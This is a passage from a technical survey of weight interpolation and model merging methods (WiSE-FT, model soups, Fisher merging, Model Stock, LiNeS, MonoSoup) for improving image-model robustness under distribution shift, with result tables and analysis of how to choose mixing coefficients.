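| DiWA, 60 runs | Random | 67.1 |
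| Best single model | Fitted first | 65.6 |
| Average along the best run | Fitted first | 67.1 |
| Output ensemble of 20 runs | Fitted first | 67.2 |
| DiWA, 20 runs | Fitted first | 67.6 |
| DiWA, 60 runs | Fitted first | 68.0 |

DiWA's best result is 1.1 points above SWAD's, but much of that lead comes from fitting the last layer before fine-tuning. With a random last layer, averaging 60 runs beats SWAD by only 0.2 points. In the lower half of the table, averaging checkpoints from one run gains 1.5 points over the best single model, compared with 2.4 for DiWA.

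Differences between runs seem to help. On OfficeHome's art domain, Ramé and colleagues averaged up to 60 sets of weights, taken either from one run or from separate runs. Both kinds of average started at the same accuracy and improved as more sets were added, but those from separate runs gradually improved more. When the runs used extreme settings or started from different last layers, the average could be worse than its members, a risk that the locality term describes.

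The formula doesn't apply directly to WiSE-FT, because a pretrained model and its fine-tuned copy come from different processes and have different biases. It is also incomplete for soups, because test inputs outside the range of the training data, such as sketches for a model trained on photographs, increase the bias as well as the variance. Averaging can't be expected to remove this added bias.

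### The centre of a basin

Another explanation is that interpolation lands closer to the true centre of a basin, which Wortsman and colleagues cite as a conjecture of Neyshabur and colleagues. *Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging* (2026) calls the related flat-minimum argument, described earlier, the common intuition.

This explanation is plausible for gains on the reference distribution. Under shift, the relevant basin is that of the shifted data. If the error on that data is the squared distance from some point θ_s, some mix beats both models exactly when the triangle formed by θ0, θ1 and θ_s has acute angles at θ0 and θ1. Calling the average "central" restates this condition without explaining why fine-tuning should satisfy it. The best α also differs between test sets, so no single mix is at the centre for all of them.

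Flatness is a poor predictor of accuracy under distribution shift. Ramé and colleagues compared averaging weights along one training run with sharpness-aware minimization, which trains for flatness directly. On OfficeHome, the two methods found similarly flat solutions, but the average was more accurate on the unseen art domain. Combining them gave flatter solutions that were less accurate than the average alone. Adding sharpness-aware minimization to a 20-run DiWA average also lowered its accuracy on that domain, from 67.3% to 66.7%.

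A gain in accuracy along the line between two models doesn't prove that the midpoint is special. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) interpolated between networks whose neurons they had reordered to match. Test accuracy rose briefly near each end, then dropped towards the midpoint. They used ordinary test data, and CLIP's curves peak nearer the middle, so CLIP's gains may have a different cause. But their results show that a small step away from a trained network can improve it without bringing it near the midpoint.

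### Spurious features that disagree

Lin and colleagues offer an explanation for the images that both models get wrong. Suppose two models classify dogs, cows and camels, and both use the animal's shape. The first also uses the background, since cows in the training pictures stand on grass. The second also uses fur color, since the camels are brown. Both models are then given a picture of a brown dog on grass.

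| | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model's logits | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Second model's logits | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The average is right even though both models are wrong. The shape counts towards "dog" in both models, while the spurious features count towards a different wrong answer in each, so averaging halves their effect.

To see how often this would happen, Lin and colleagues give each model two reliable and three spurious features, and the two models share none of them. Each feature casts one vote. Under shift, each spurious feature has probability p of voting for one of the three classes at random, so it votes for any particular wrong class with probability p/3.

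A single model fails if all three spurious votes go to the same wrong class, which has probability 2p³/27. If two go to one wrong class and the third to the other, the class with two votes ties with the right one. This has probability 6p³/27, and guessing between them is wrong half the time. Accuracy is therefore 1 − 5p³/27, or 86.5% at p = 0.9. The accuracy stated in the paper's proposition is instead 1 − p³/9, which would be 91.9%, but the paper's simulations gave 86.6%.

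The average has four reliable votes against six spurious ones. At least five spurious votes must go to the same wrong class to outvote the right one, or four to tie with it. Its accuracy is

1 − 2p⁵/81 − 17p⁶/729

or 97.3% at p = 0.9. Both models use unreliable features, and the average uses twice as many of them, but they rarely all fail in the same direction.

The theory predicts that the average will correct some images that both models get wrong, and WiSE-FT does. Images that both original models got right and WiSE-FT got wrong made up only about 0.5% of each test set. The share that WiSE-FT got right after both models had failed was larger, especially under shift. On ImageNet-R, the gap between the two shares was larger than WiSE-FT's entire improvement over the better model. That improvement is 1.1 points by the published ViT-B/16 accuracies, so WiSE-FT must have corrected both models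 on more than about 1.6% of the images.

This evidence supports the idea that the two models' mistakes point in different directions, but it doesn't show that spurious features are the reason. Random errors in the logits would produce the same pattern whenever there are three or more classes.

The theory also helps with the puzzle of iWildCam, where a zero-shot model that scored only 15.5 improved the fine-tuned one. For a model with n_v reliable and n_s spurious features, accuracy under shift rises with

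[n_v + (1 − p)n_s] / √n_s

and for two models without shared features one adds up their counts. At p = 0.9, a model with 5 reliable and 20 spurious features gets 1.57. Averaging it with a model that has 20 spurious features and no reliable ones lowers this to 1.42, but if the second model has just one reliable feature, the result is 1.58. A weak model can therefore help a little, provided that it knows something the stronger one doesn't.

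### When both models share a shortcut

If both models in the animal example used the background, both would output (0.4, 0.6, 0), and so would their average, so averaging would not help. Lin and colleagues tested this limit with two altered versions of MNIST's handwritten digits. In MultiColorMNIST, each picture contains 32 colored patches, and in training the color of every patch corresponds to the digit. In SingleColorMNIST, all the patches have the same color, so there is only one spurious feature to learn. Under shift, each color feature has probability p of no longer corresponding to the label. The table gives accuracy in percent.

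| Data | Models combined | p = 0.7 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiColorMNIST | 1 | 71.7 | 49.3 | 26.7 |
| MultiColorMNIST | 2 | 78.9 | 56.0 | 29.9 |
| MultiColorMNIST | 16 | 86.8 | 64.9 | 34.5 |
| SingleColorMNIST | 1 | 37.4 | 27.9 | 19.3 |
| SingleColorMNIST | 2 | 37.3 | 27.8 | 19.2 |
| SingleColorMNIST | 16 | 37.4 | 27.8 | 19.2 |

When there were many spurious features, different models relied on different patches, and combining 16 models improved results by up to 15.5 points, but even 16 models gained nothing when there was one shared shortcut. These were output ensembles of small networks trained from different random weights, because no suitable pretrained model was available.

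In *Fuse to Forget*, Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023) found the same pattern when averaging weights. They fine-tuned copies of the text model BERT to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and planted artificial shortcuts in part of the data. One shortcut made the label depend on the order of two special tokens. An even average of two copies with different shortcuts still classified reviews well but had largely lost both shortcuts. When two copies shared one shortcut and each had another of its own, the average kept the shared one with a small drop in accuracy and mostly lost the others.

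An average of six copies, each with a different shortcut, followed each shortcut at about chance level and judged the original reviews significantly better than the individual copies did. Training one model on all six datasets together removed only a few of the shortcuts. Zaman and colleagues found that skills the copies share tend to depend on similar weights in each copy, while unshared skills tend to depend on different weights, so averaging dilutes only the unshared skills.

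For WiSE-FT, this suggests that interpolation can weaken shortcuts learned in fine-tuning, but not those the pretrained model already had. A fine-tuned model starts as a copy of the pretrained one and probably keeps many of its shortcuts. As explained earlier, a shared spurious feature can even have more influence in an average of weights than in an average of outputs.

### Curbing the fine-tuned model's confidence

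Mistakes cancel only if the two models have similar influence on the average. Multiplying the first model's logits in the animal example by 3 gives (1.2, 1.8, 0), and the average with the second model becomes (0.8, 0.9, 0.3), which again predicts the wrong class. Any multiplier above 2 makes the average wrong.

Lin and colleagues therefore proposed balanced averaging (BANG), which makes the fine-tuned model less confident before interpolating. It uses two existing training techniques. Label smoothing lowers the target for the right class from 100% to a figure such as 80% and spreads the rest over the other classes. Mixup trains on blends of two images, with the labels blended in the same proportion. The table shows percent accuracy for CLIP ViT-B/16.

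| Model | ImageNet | Average under shift | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3 | 53.8 | 36.7 |
| Fine-tuning with both techniques | 82.9 | 56.6 | 43.6 |
| WiSE-FT | 81.7 | 63.0 | 52.2 |
| BANG with both techniques | 81.6 | 64.9 | 58.2 |

BANG raises average accuracy under shift from 63.0% to 64.9% and leaves ImageNet accuracy almost unchanged. Accuracy rises by 6.0 points on ImageNet-A, where the fine-tuned model was very overconfident, and by an average of about one point on the other four test sets. Mixup alone raises average accuracy under shift to 64.7%, and label smoothing alone raises it to 63.9%.

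Some of the improvement may come from a better fine-tuned model, since the two techniques raised its accuracy on ImageNet-A by 6.9 points before any averaging. In the test described earlier, Lin and colleagues reached 64.1% just by scaling down the ordinary fine-tuned model's weights, so lower confidence could account for up to about 60% of BANG's gain.

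## Choosing the mixing coefficient without data from the shifted distribution

The best α depends on each model's error on the shifted data. In the last section's noise model, the best α is b²/(b² + v), and both b and v can change with the shift. Developers usually have labelled validation data only from the reference distribution, and choosing α on those data tends to give the fine-tuned model too much weight.

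In Wortsman and colleagues' α sweep for CLIP ViT-B/16, ImageNet accuracy peaks at 82.6% for α between 0.65 and 0.75, while average accuracy under shift peaks at 63.5% for α = 0.4. Choosing α by ImageNet accuracy would therefore give accuracy under shift 2.1 to 3.7 points below that peak. *DaWin* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar loss for the smaller ViT-B/32. An α chosen on ImageNet validation data gave 51.0% under shift, compared with 55.0% when a separate α was chosen for each shifted set using its test labels. Using a separate α for each of the five sets probably explains little of that gap, since it adds only 0.4 points in the ViT-B/16 sweep.

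### An equal mix as the default

Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the shift. For the largest CLIP model, this gives 76.9% accuracy under shift, and the best single α gives 77.4%. The gap is also 0.5 points for ViT-B/16. They chose the best α from the test results, so a developer without shifted data couldn't count on matching that accuracy.

The default of α = 0.5 works well here because accuracy changes little with α near its peak. For the largest model, every tested α from 0.2 to 0.5 comes within 0.7 points of the best average. The loss can be larger on a single test set. On ImageNet-A, for example, ViT-B/16 scores 2.4 points lower with the default than with the best α.

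Under the noise model, an equal mix has an error of (b² + v)/4, which is lower than the errors of both the zero-shot and fine-tuned models unless one of those errors is more than three times the other. On the YTBB-Robust video frames, the fine-tuned model made eight times as many errors as the zero-shot model, and the equal mix did worse than the zero-shot model. But the threshold of three is only a rough guide, because classification errors are not squared errors, and it is too high for some models. ALIGN's error rate on ImageNet was only twice as high before fine-tuning as after it, and the equal mix was still 1.9 points worse than the fine-tuned model.

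### Where an equal mix does badly

Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, found a much worse case in Camelyon, a dataset for classifying tissue images as tumour or normal. They fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 on all 302,436 training images, and also on smaller sets of 1,500, 7,500 and 15,000 images per class. The table gives percent accuracy and averages the results for the three smaller sets.

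| α | All data, familiar hospitals | All data, new hospital | Less data, familiar hospitals | Less data, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.5 | 51.6 | 50.5 | 51.6 |
| 0.5 | 75.7 | 70.6 | 61.3 | 60.0 |
| 1 | 99.5 | 94.3 | 91.2 | 87.7 |

Zero-shot CLIP is close to guessing on this task, so averaging the weights can preserve little zero-shot accuracy. When fine-tuning uses all the data, the equal mix is 24 points less accurate than the fine-tuned model at the new hospital. With less data, the gap is 28 points, and the mix's accuracy of 60.0% is about 10 points below the average of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models' accuracies (69.6%).

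Singh and colleagues tried only these three values and chose α = 1, which had the highest accuracy on reference validation data. This was the right choice here. They found that WiSE-FT was the only method to improve CLIP's robustness on Camelyon at every data size, but this is not evidence for interpolation, because α = 1 means no averaging.

Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned on 1 to 50 images per class and found that, on average across seven datasets, a smaller α was better when there was less data. Results on Camelyon show that the best α also depends on whether the pretrained model can do the task.

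The default has also done badly in other settings:

- *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tested interpolation on reward models that had learned from a weaker model's judgments. In one setting α = 0.75 helped somewhat, but smaller values made the models substantially worse on both the original and the shifted preferences. Two other settings showed the same pattern more strongly.
- *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) fine-tuned CLIP on partly masked images and found that a middle α was no longer close to the best. The suggested reason is that this kind of fine-tuning may move the weights out of the pretrained model's basin.
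- *OPDArena* (2026) tested nine coefficients from 0 to 2 on five language models. The best values were between 0 and 1 after supervised fine-tuning, but above 1 after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. An equal mix would undo half of a change that should have gone further.

### Allowing a small loss of reference accuracy

A developer with only reference data can choose a better α than the one that maximizes reference accuracy. One rule is to take the smallest α whose reference accuracy is within a set tolerance, such as one percentage point, of the fine-tuned model's. This rule uses the flat top of the reference curve, where moving a long way back towards the pretrained model barely lowers reference accuracy. Wortsman and colleagues checked tolerances of 0, 0.1 and 1 percentage point for CLIP models of many sizes with a fine-tuned last layer, and found that accuracy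 under shift could improve without reference accuracy falling by more than these amounts.

Applied to their published sweeps, the one-point rule gives these average accuracies under shift:

| Model | α from the rule | Rule | α = 0.5 | Best α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14@336px, all layers | 0.35 | 77.4 | 76.9 | 77.4 |
| ViT-B/16, all layers | 0.40 | 63.5 | 63.0 | 63.5 |
| ViT-L/14@336px, last layer | 0.60 | 75.7 | 75.9 | 75.9 |
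| ViT-B/16, last layer | 0.60 | 60.5 | 61.0 | 61.1 |

The rule finds the best α for both models with all layers fine-tuned, though this is partly luck, and it does slightly worse than the default on the other two. Its main advantage is adapting when the default is far from the best α. On Camelyon it would rule out the equal mix, which loses 24 points at the familiar hospitals when all the data are used. For BASIC-L, where the equal mix was less robust than the original model, even a tolerance of zero allows α = 0.2, which gave the best accuracy under shift.

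The tolerance has to be larger than the noise in the validation score. With 1,000 validation images and an accuracy of 86%, the standard error is about 1.1 points. Testing all the mixes on the same images cancels some of this noise, but a tolerance of 0.1 points would still be too small with so few images.

The rule also assumes that a larger share of the pretrained model helps under shift, which reference data can't confirm.

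### Other tasks as stand-ins for the shift

If the shifted data are unavailable, data from another shift or task may be used to choose the mixing coefficient α. PAINT did this with one familiar dataset, which represented the abilities a model should keep.

Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026) tested whether a value of α carries over to new cases in *Losing the name before the box*. They fine-tuned object detectors, which draw boxes around things in a picture, on 185 images from a narrow domain, then measured how many objects outside the new list of classes the detectors still boxed. Accuracy in the narrow domain was a poor guide to how many of these objects a detector boxed. When they compared pairs of YOLOX detectors fine-tuned to different depths or with different seeds, the more accurate model also boxed more of these objects in only 12 to 21% of pairs.

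Bui and colleagues chose α by limiting how much accuracy could fall in the narrow domain. They also checked the choice by leaving out one combination of detector and domain, picking α from the rest, and applying it to the one left out. This gave α = 0.75, which improved coverage in every case they tried, across three detector designs and two domains, and lowered accuracy in the narrow domain by at most 2.47 points. They class this value as exploratory because they had not fixed it before the experiments. The left-out cases also closely resembled the others, so the check provides little evidence about a very different shift.

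### Three rules on one curve

The table uses the ViT-B/16 sweep to compare the default, the tolerance rule and the stand-in rule. In this example, the developer has ImageNet data and one stand-in dataset, and the model is later evaluated on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. Accuracies are in percent, and where several values of α tie, the table uses the smallest.

| Rule | α | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
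|---|---|---|---|---|
| No averaging | 1 | 81.3 | 49.6 | 36.7 |
| Highest ImageNet accuracy | 0.65 | 82.6 | 55.5 | 48.9 |
| Default | 0.50 | 81.7 | 57.3 | 52.2 |
| Within one point of the fine-tuned model | 0.40 | 80.5 | 57.7 | 53.8 |
| Stand-in: ImageNet-Sketch | 0.40 | 80.5 | 57.7 | 53.8 |
| Stand-in: ImageNetV2 | 0.70 | 82.6 | 55.0 | 47.4 |
| Best average on the two targets | 0.30 | 78.9 | 57.5 | 54.6 |

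The tolerance rule and the sketches both give α = 0.4, which scores 0.4 points higher than the default on ObjectNet and 1.6 points higher on ImageNet-A. It scores 1.2 points lower on ImageNet, so the default is still reasonable for a developer who expects mostly ordinary photographs.

When α is chosen on a stand-in dataset, the result depends heavily on which dataset is used. A dataset like ImageNetV2 is the easiest stand-in for a developer to make, since it only requires collecting the reference data again, but it is so similar to ImageNet that it leads to nearly the same α as ImageNet itself. For this model, averaging matters more than the exact α, since even the α chosen on ImageNetV2 beats the unmixed fine-tuned model by 5.4 points on ObjectNet and 10.7 on ImageNet-A.

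### Using unlabelled test data

Sometimes the shifted inputs are available but their labels are not. In *The Mean is the Mirage*, Ambekar, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues (2026) consider unlabelled batches of medical scans from a clinic whose data the models were not trained on. They argue that plain averaging is often unreliable in this setting, and they use the entropy of the models' predictions to adapt the merge to the incoming scans.

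Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. If a model gives class j the probability p_j, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_j ln p_j

The entropy of a prediction is 0 when one class has all the probability and highest when all the classes are equally likely. AdaWiSE, which Döbler, Feil and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Robust Fine-Tuning and Adaptation of Zero-Shot Models via Adaptive Weight-Space Ensembling*, searches during testing for the mixing coefficient α that gives the mixed model's predictions the lowest entropy. It uses Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the entropies measured so far and uses it to choose the next α to try. This reduces the number of mixed models that have to be run on the data.

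Entropy is useful for choosing the mixing coefficient only if low-entropy predictions tend to be correct. Oh and colleagues compared the relative entropy of zero-shot and fine-tuned CLIP on each image with their relative loss, which requires the label. The two were strongly correlated overall, but not on images that both models got wrong, and WiSE-FT's gains on some test sets depend on correcting those mistakes.

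Their own method, DaWin, skips the search and sets α separately for each image:

α(x) = e^(−H1) / (e^(−H0) + e^(−H1))

where H0 and H1 are the entropies of the pretrained and fine-tuned models' predictions. To avoid building a new network for every image, DaWin groups similar values of α and builds only two to five mixed models for each test set. Compared with WiSE-FT, it raised average accuracy under shift by 2.7 to 3.3 points on three CLIP models and lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.1 to 0.4. It needs both original models to run on every image before the mixed one does, and by default it also adjusts α using the whole test set at once, so it suits large batches better than single requests.

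Choosing α by entropy can fail when a model is confidently wrong. Suppose there are two classes, and the pretrained model gives the right one a probability of 60% while the fine-tuned model gives the wrong one 98%. Their entropies are 0.67 and 0.10 nats. If the mixed model's logits are a weighted average of the two models' logits, with weight α on the fine-tuned model, only an α below about 0.09 gives the right answer. But entropy is lowest at α = 1, so minimizing it selects the fine-tuned model, which is wrong. DaWin's formula gives α = 0.64, which also produces the wrong answer.

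The same thing can happen across a whole test set, such as ImageNet-A, where fine-tuned CLIP is very overconfident. Multiplying a model's logits by a constant above 1 also lowers its entropy without changing its answers. Oh and colleagues try to prevent this by calibrating both models on reference validation data, but Kumar and colleagues found that such calibration often fails under distribution shift.

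### Tuning α on the test set

Many papers avoid the problem by choosing α on the same benchmarks they use to report results. The camera-trap study described earlier did this, as did the projector study when it took its interpolation curve from the evaluation data. The resulting scores are achievable with some α, but they are higher than a developer can expect when choosing α by a rule set in advance.

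In *ZooClaw-FashionSigLIP2*, Xue and Xu (2026) interpolate Google's SigLIP2 with a fine-tuned copy to make a model that finds pictures of clothes from a written description. They tested ten values of α on three benchmarks and chose 0.4, which had the largest minimum lead over two rival models. They defend this way of choosing α as standard practice for WiSE-FT and argue that it carries little risk of overfitting, because α is a single number that sets a point on the line between two fixed models. They add that any α from 0.3 to 0.6 would have produced a model that beat every baseline.

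The argument is reasonable for the large effects. On Fashion200k, a benchmark outside the training catalogue, recall in the first ten results was 0.261 for the original model, 0.248 for the fine-tuned one and 0.286 for the mix. Picking the best of ten similar mixes is unlikely to produce a gain of that size. But it could easily produce the mix's lead of 0.003 over the best rival, which scored 0.283. The mix also leads only under new relevance judgments made by a language model. On the benchmark's original labels, the rival was 2.7 points ahead.

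The range from 0.3 to 0.6 is weaker support than it seems, since Xue and Xu found it on the same three benchmarks. The appeal to standard practice is only partly right. Wortsman and colleagues reported the best α on the test data, but they listed it separately from the results for α = 0.5. Xue and Xu could have done the same, because 0.5 is inside their range and needs no tuning.

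## Coefficients set layer by layer and averages of few models

The rules in the last section choose one α for the whole network, but fine-tuning affects some layers differently from others. Suppose it can add up to 10 points on the reference task, only through the late layers, and can reduce accuracy under shift by up to 6 points, only through the early ones. Under the squared-distance formulas used for patching, an equal mix of the pretrained and fine-tuned weights gains 7.5 points on the reference task and loses 1.5 under shift. Keeping the late layers fine-tuned and the early ones pretrained would gain all 10 points and lose nothing.

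Experiments have found differences between layers. In *Model Stock*, Jang, Yun and Han (2024) fine-tuned 50 copies of CLIP ViT-B/32 on ImageNet with different random seeds. The changes to the biases (constants added to a neuron's input) were much more similar across copies than the changes to the large weight matrices. In their work on the alignment tax, Lin and colleagues found that averaging different layers of a language model gave very different trade-offs, so they gave groups of layers their own coefficients.

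Ten possible coefficients for each of 12 layers give 10¹² mixes, far too many to test, so the coefficients have to come from a formula or be fitted to data. Fitting them to reference data can favour the fine-tuned model too much, as it does with a single α.

### Fisher merging

The finest division gives every weight its own coefficient. Michael Matena and Colin Raffel did this in *Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging* (2021). They estimated how important each weight is to a model by its Fisher information, which is large when a small change to the weight would change the model's predictions a lot.

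*Model Merging* describes the reasoning as Bayesian. Each model provides an uncertain estimate of the best weights. For a single weight, model i's estimate is a normal distribution centred on θ_i with variance 1/F_i, where F_i is the Fisher information. The merged value that is most likely under all the estimates together minimizes the sum of F_i(θ − θ_i)², which gives

θ = (F_1θ_1 + F_2θ_2 + … + F_kθ_k) / (F_1 + F_2 + … + F_k)

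If a weight is 2 in one model, with Fisher information 3, and 4 in another, with Fisher information 1, the merged weight is 2.5. A plain average would give 3.

Estimating F takes a set of examples and a gradient calculation for each model. *Merging by Matching Models in Task Parameter Subspaces* (2023) found that an estimate based on the examples' actual labels, which needs less computation, worked better for merging than the exact definition. *Fishers for Free* (2025) instead reuses the squared gradients that common optimizers store during training. Across eight datasets, this substitute did considerably better than the Fisher information, although it could perform worse when fine-tuning had stopped too early. The success of both shortcuts suggests that the benefit doesn't depend on the exact Bayesian argument.

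Fisher merging is not obviously suited to improving robustness. When it merges a pretrained model with its fine-tuned copy, it gives each fine-tuned weight the coefficient F_1/(F_0 + F_1). If F_1 is computed on ordinary photographs of tortoises, it may be large for the weights that detect the background. The penalty on distance from the pretrained weights has a similar problem.

### Learned soups

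Wortsman and colleagues fitted the coefficients directly in 2022, using the 72 CLIP models from their soup experiments. A learned soup gives model i the share α_i and picks the shares that minimize

Σ_j ℓ(β × f(x_j; α_1θ_1 + … + α_kθ_k), y_j)

where ℓ is the loss on held-out image x_j with label y_j, and β is a fitted constant that adjusts the model's confidence. A softmax keeps the shares positive and makes them add up to 1. Gradient descent made three passes over the held-out 2% of ImageNet's training images. A second version fitted separate shares for each layer.

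| Soup | ImageNet | Average of the five shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 79.97 | 51.45 |
| Greedy | 81.03 | 50.75 |
| Learned, one share per model | 80.89 | 51.07 |
| Learned, separate shares for each layer | 81.37 | 50.87 |

The layer-by-layer soup has the highest ImageNet accuracy, but it beats the greedy soup by only 0.34 points there and 0.12 points under distribution shift. Using a separate coefficient for each layer, rather than one per model, raises accuracy by 0.48 points on ImageNet, which supplied the data for fitting, but lowers it by 0.20 points under distribution shift.

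The method also needs every model in memory at once, which takes about 25 GB for 72 copies of this small network. Wortsman and colleagues say this requirement hinders its use with large networks.

### Two fine-tuned models and an angle

Model Stock needs only two fine-tuned models and no data for merging. Jang and colleagues based it on their observation that, within each layer, the task vectors of their 50 fine-tuned copies all had almost the same length l, and any two had almost the same angle φ between them.

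Let μ be the average of a very large number of such task vectors. The aim is to get as close to μ as possible using only τ1, τ2 and the pretrained weights. By symmetry, the closest point is some multiple t of the mean update τ̄ = (τ1 + τ2)/2. The squared distance ‖μ − tτ̄‖² is smallest when

t = (μ · τ̄) / ‖τ̄‖²

The regularity gives both parts of this fraction. Almost every term in τ1 · μ is a product of two different task vectors, so τ1 · μ = l² cos φ. The same holds for τ2, and therefore for τ̄. The squared length of τ̄ is (l² + l² + 2l² cos φ)/4, or l²(1 + cos φ)/2. Dividing the first by the second gives

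t = 2 cos φ / (1 + cos φ)

A layer with cos φ of 0.5 keeps 0.67 of the mean update, and a layer with cos φ of 0.2 keeps 0.33. The remaining weight goes to the pretrained model. The rule shrinks the update most in layers where the two copies disagree most, in effect treating their disagreement as noise. With N copies, the fraction kept is N cos φ/(1 + (N − 1) cos φ), which approaches 1 as N grows.

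The derivation assumes that the copies differ only in their random seed. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues' 2,415 pairs of CLIP models had different training settings, so the formula was much less justified for them.

Jang and colleagues tested the rule on copies of CLIP ViT-B/32 that had finished fine-tuning. Each accuracy cell gives ImageNet accuracy, then average accuracy under the five shifts.

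| Copies merged | Plain average | Model Stock | Distance of Model Stock from μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.2 / 47.8 | 80.3 / 50.4 | 7.62 |
| 3 | 80.4 / 48.2 | 80.4 / 50.2 | 6.49 |
| 4 | 80.5 / 48.5 | 80.5 / 49.8 | 5.16 |

Scaling back the mean of two fine-tuned copies adds 2.6 points under shift and almost nothing on ImageNet. Mixing in the pretrained model, as WiSE-FT does, explains the improvement under shift better than getting closer to the centre, μ, which is Jang and colleagues' explanation. In their table, accuracy under shift falls as the merged model gets closer to μ, and it is only 48.9% for the average of all 50 copies, which is their estimate of μ. Their maps of the error also show that the best weights for all five shifted test sets lay between the pretrained model and μ, and were much closer to the pretrained model for harsh shifts such as ImageNet-A. The angle between two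 fine-tuned copies contains no information about which shifted data the model will be used on.

Jang and colleagues tested different versions of the rule, merging the two copies after every epoch and continuing training from the result. The test shows how much the separate layers matter.

| How the ratio was set | ImageNet | Average under shift |
|---|---|---|
| One ratio, from the angle between all weights | 79.7 | 46.4 |
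| One ratio, from the main transformer blocks only | 79.6 | 48.3 |
| A ratio for each layer | 80.1 | 48.8 |

Taking the single ratio from better-chosen layers closes most of the 2.4-point gap under shift between the first and last rows. Using separate ratios adds about another 0.5 points on both measures.

### Scaling by depth

Wang, Favero and colleagues (2024), in *LiNeS*, used a simpler pattern that needs only one fine-tuned model. They multiply the update in layer ℓ of L by

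λ_ℓ = a + b(ℓ − 1)/(L − 1)

so the scale rises evenly from a in the first layer to a + b in the last. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, the first of 12 layers keeps a tenth of its update, the sixth about half, and the last all of it. The idea is that early layers detect general features, which many tasks need, while late layers are more specialized.

To test this, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on each of eight tasks and measured its accuracy on that task and on the other seven. Fine-tuning raised average accuracy on the trained task from 48.3% to 90.5% and lowered it on the others to 38.0%. Shrinking the early layers' updates brought accuracy on the other tasks back up to 48.0% and kept it at 90.3% on the trained task. Shrinking the late layers' updates instead sharply reduced accuracy on the trained task.

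They chose the strength of the scaling for each model using labelled data from both the trained task and the others. PAINT uses the same information to choose α, so the natural baseline is an ordinary interpolation chosen the same way, but this comparison doesn't include one. They did compare the two approaches directly on ImageNet, using 70 fine-tuned CLIP models with a = b = 0.5 for all of them. Interpolating between the pretrained weights and the scaled model gave a better average trade-off curve than WiSE-FT on all five shifts.

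It is less certain that this is because early layers hold the general knowledge. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared the internal signals of a fragile fine-tuned CLIP model with those of the pretrained one. The signals were nearly unchanged in the first four blocks, with a similarity of about 0.97, but similarity fell to 0.67 in the last. The harm is therefore most visible in the layers that LiNeS scales back least. This doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues, because small changes in early layers can add up to large ones later.

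### Strong and weak directions in one update

MonoSoup, which Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues introduced in February 2026, divides the update within each layer. It needs only one fine-tuned model and no data.

The update to a layer is a matrix ΔW, and singular value decomposition writes it as a sum of simple pieces:

ΔW = σ_1u_1v_1ᵀ + σ_2u_2v_2ᵀ + …

Each piece responds to one pattern in the layer's input, v_i, and adds one pattern to its output, u_i. The singular value σ_i is the strength of the piece, and the pieces are ordered from strongest to weakest. MonoSoup puts the first k pieces in a strong part and the rest in a weak part. One version uses the smallest k for which the first k pieces account for 80% of the sum of the squared singular values. The other sets k automatically, based on how evenly the singular values are spread.

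The two parts then get different coefficients:

λ_weak = ρ + (1 − ρ)c and λ_strong = 1 − λ_weak

Here ρ is (σ_(k+1)/σ_1)², the squared ratio of the weak part's largest singular value to the largest overall, and c is the length of the weak part divided by the length of the whole update. Suppose a layer's update has singular values of 6, 3, 2 and 1. Their squares are 36, 9, 4 and 1, so the first two pieces account for 90% of the total and form the strong part. Then ρ = (2/6)² = 0.11 and c = √(5/50) = 0.32, which gives a coefficient of 0.39 for the weak part and 0.61 for the strong part. Ordinary interpolation would use the same α for both.

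Earlier work had suggested deleting the weak part as noise. On 20 fairly small image tasks, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues kept only 5% of the singular values and lost almost no accuracy. On ImageNet, deletion lowered accuracy on both reference and shifted data, even when the remaining singular values accounted for 95% of the sum of squares, probably because a task with 1,000 varied classes requires many small adjustments. MonoSoup keeps these adjustments but generally shrinks them more than the strong ones.

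The calculation takes about three seconds for CLIP ViT-B/32 and 83 seconds for a language model with 14 billion weights. It helps less for models trained with LoRA, because a LoRA update has only a few nonzero singular values and so almost no weak part.

### The same models with a well-chosen α

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared single-model methods on four of the 70 CLIP models, those with the highest and lowest accuracy on ImageNet and under shift. The table averages their results over the four. For WiSE-FT, they used the α that did best on the shifted test sets.

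| Method | ImageNet | Average under shift |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 77.5 | 43.5 |
| WiSE-FT, best α | 78.0 | 47.9 |
| LiNeS | 78.5 | 46.7 |
| MonoSoup, automatic split | 78.5 | 47.0 |
| MonoSoup, 80% split | 78.7 | 48.1 |

Plain interpolation accounts for 4.4 of the 4.6 points the best method gains under shift. The automatic version of MonoSoup scores 0.9 points lower than WiSE-FT under shift and 0.5 points higher on ImageNet. WiSE-FT's α was chosen from the test results, which gives it an unfair advantage under shift but lowers its accuracy on ImageNet. The tables omit α = 0.5, which also needs no data and is the most relevant alternative for a developer.

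On two other CLIP models, which started from the zero-shot classifier, MonoSoup reached 53.1% and 53.2% under shift, compared with 52.5% and 52.6% for WiSE-FT with its best α. The two methods differed by only 0.1 points in ImageNet accuracy. Model Stock, which used both models, scored 79.8% on ImageNet and 50.9% under shift. This is a point higher than WiSE-FT on ImageNet but 1.6 points lower under shift, so Model Stock mostly trades robustness for ImageNet accuracy.

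The stronger evidence for MonoSoup is that, averaged over all 70 models, interpolating between the pretrained model and the MonoSoup version gave a better trade-off curve than WiSE-FT or LiNeS on every shifted test set. Treating directions differently therefore seems to bring an improvement that no single α can, though usually of less than a point.

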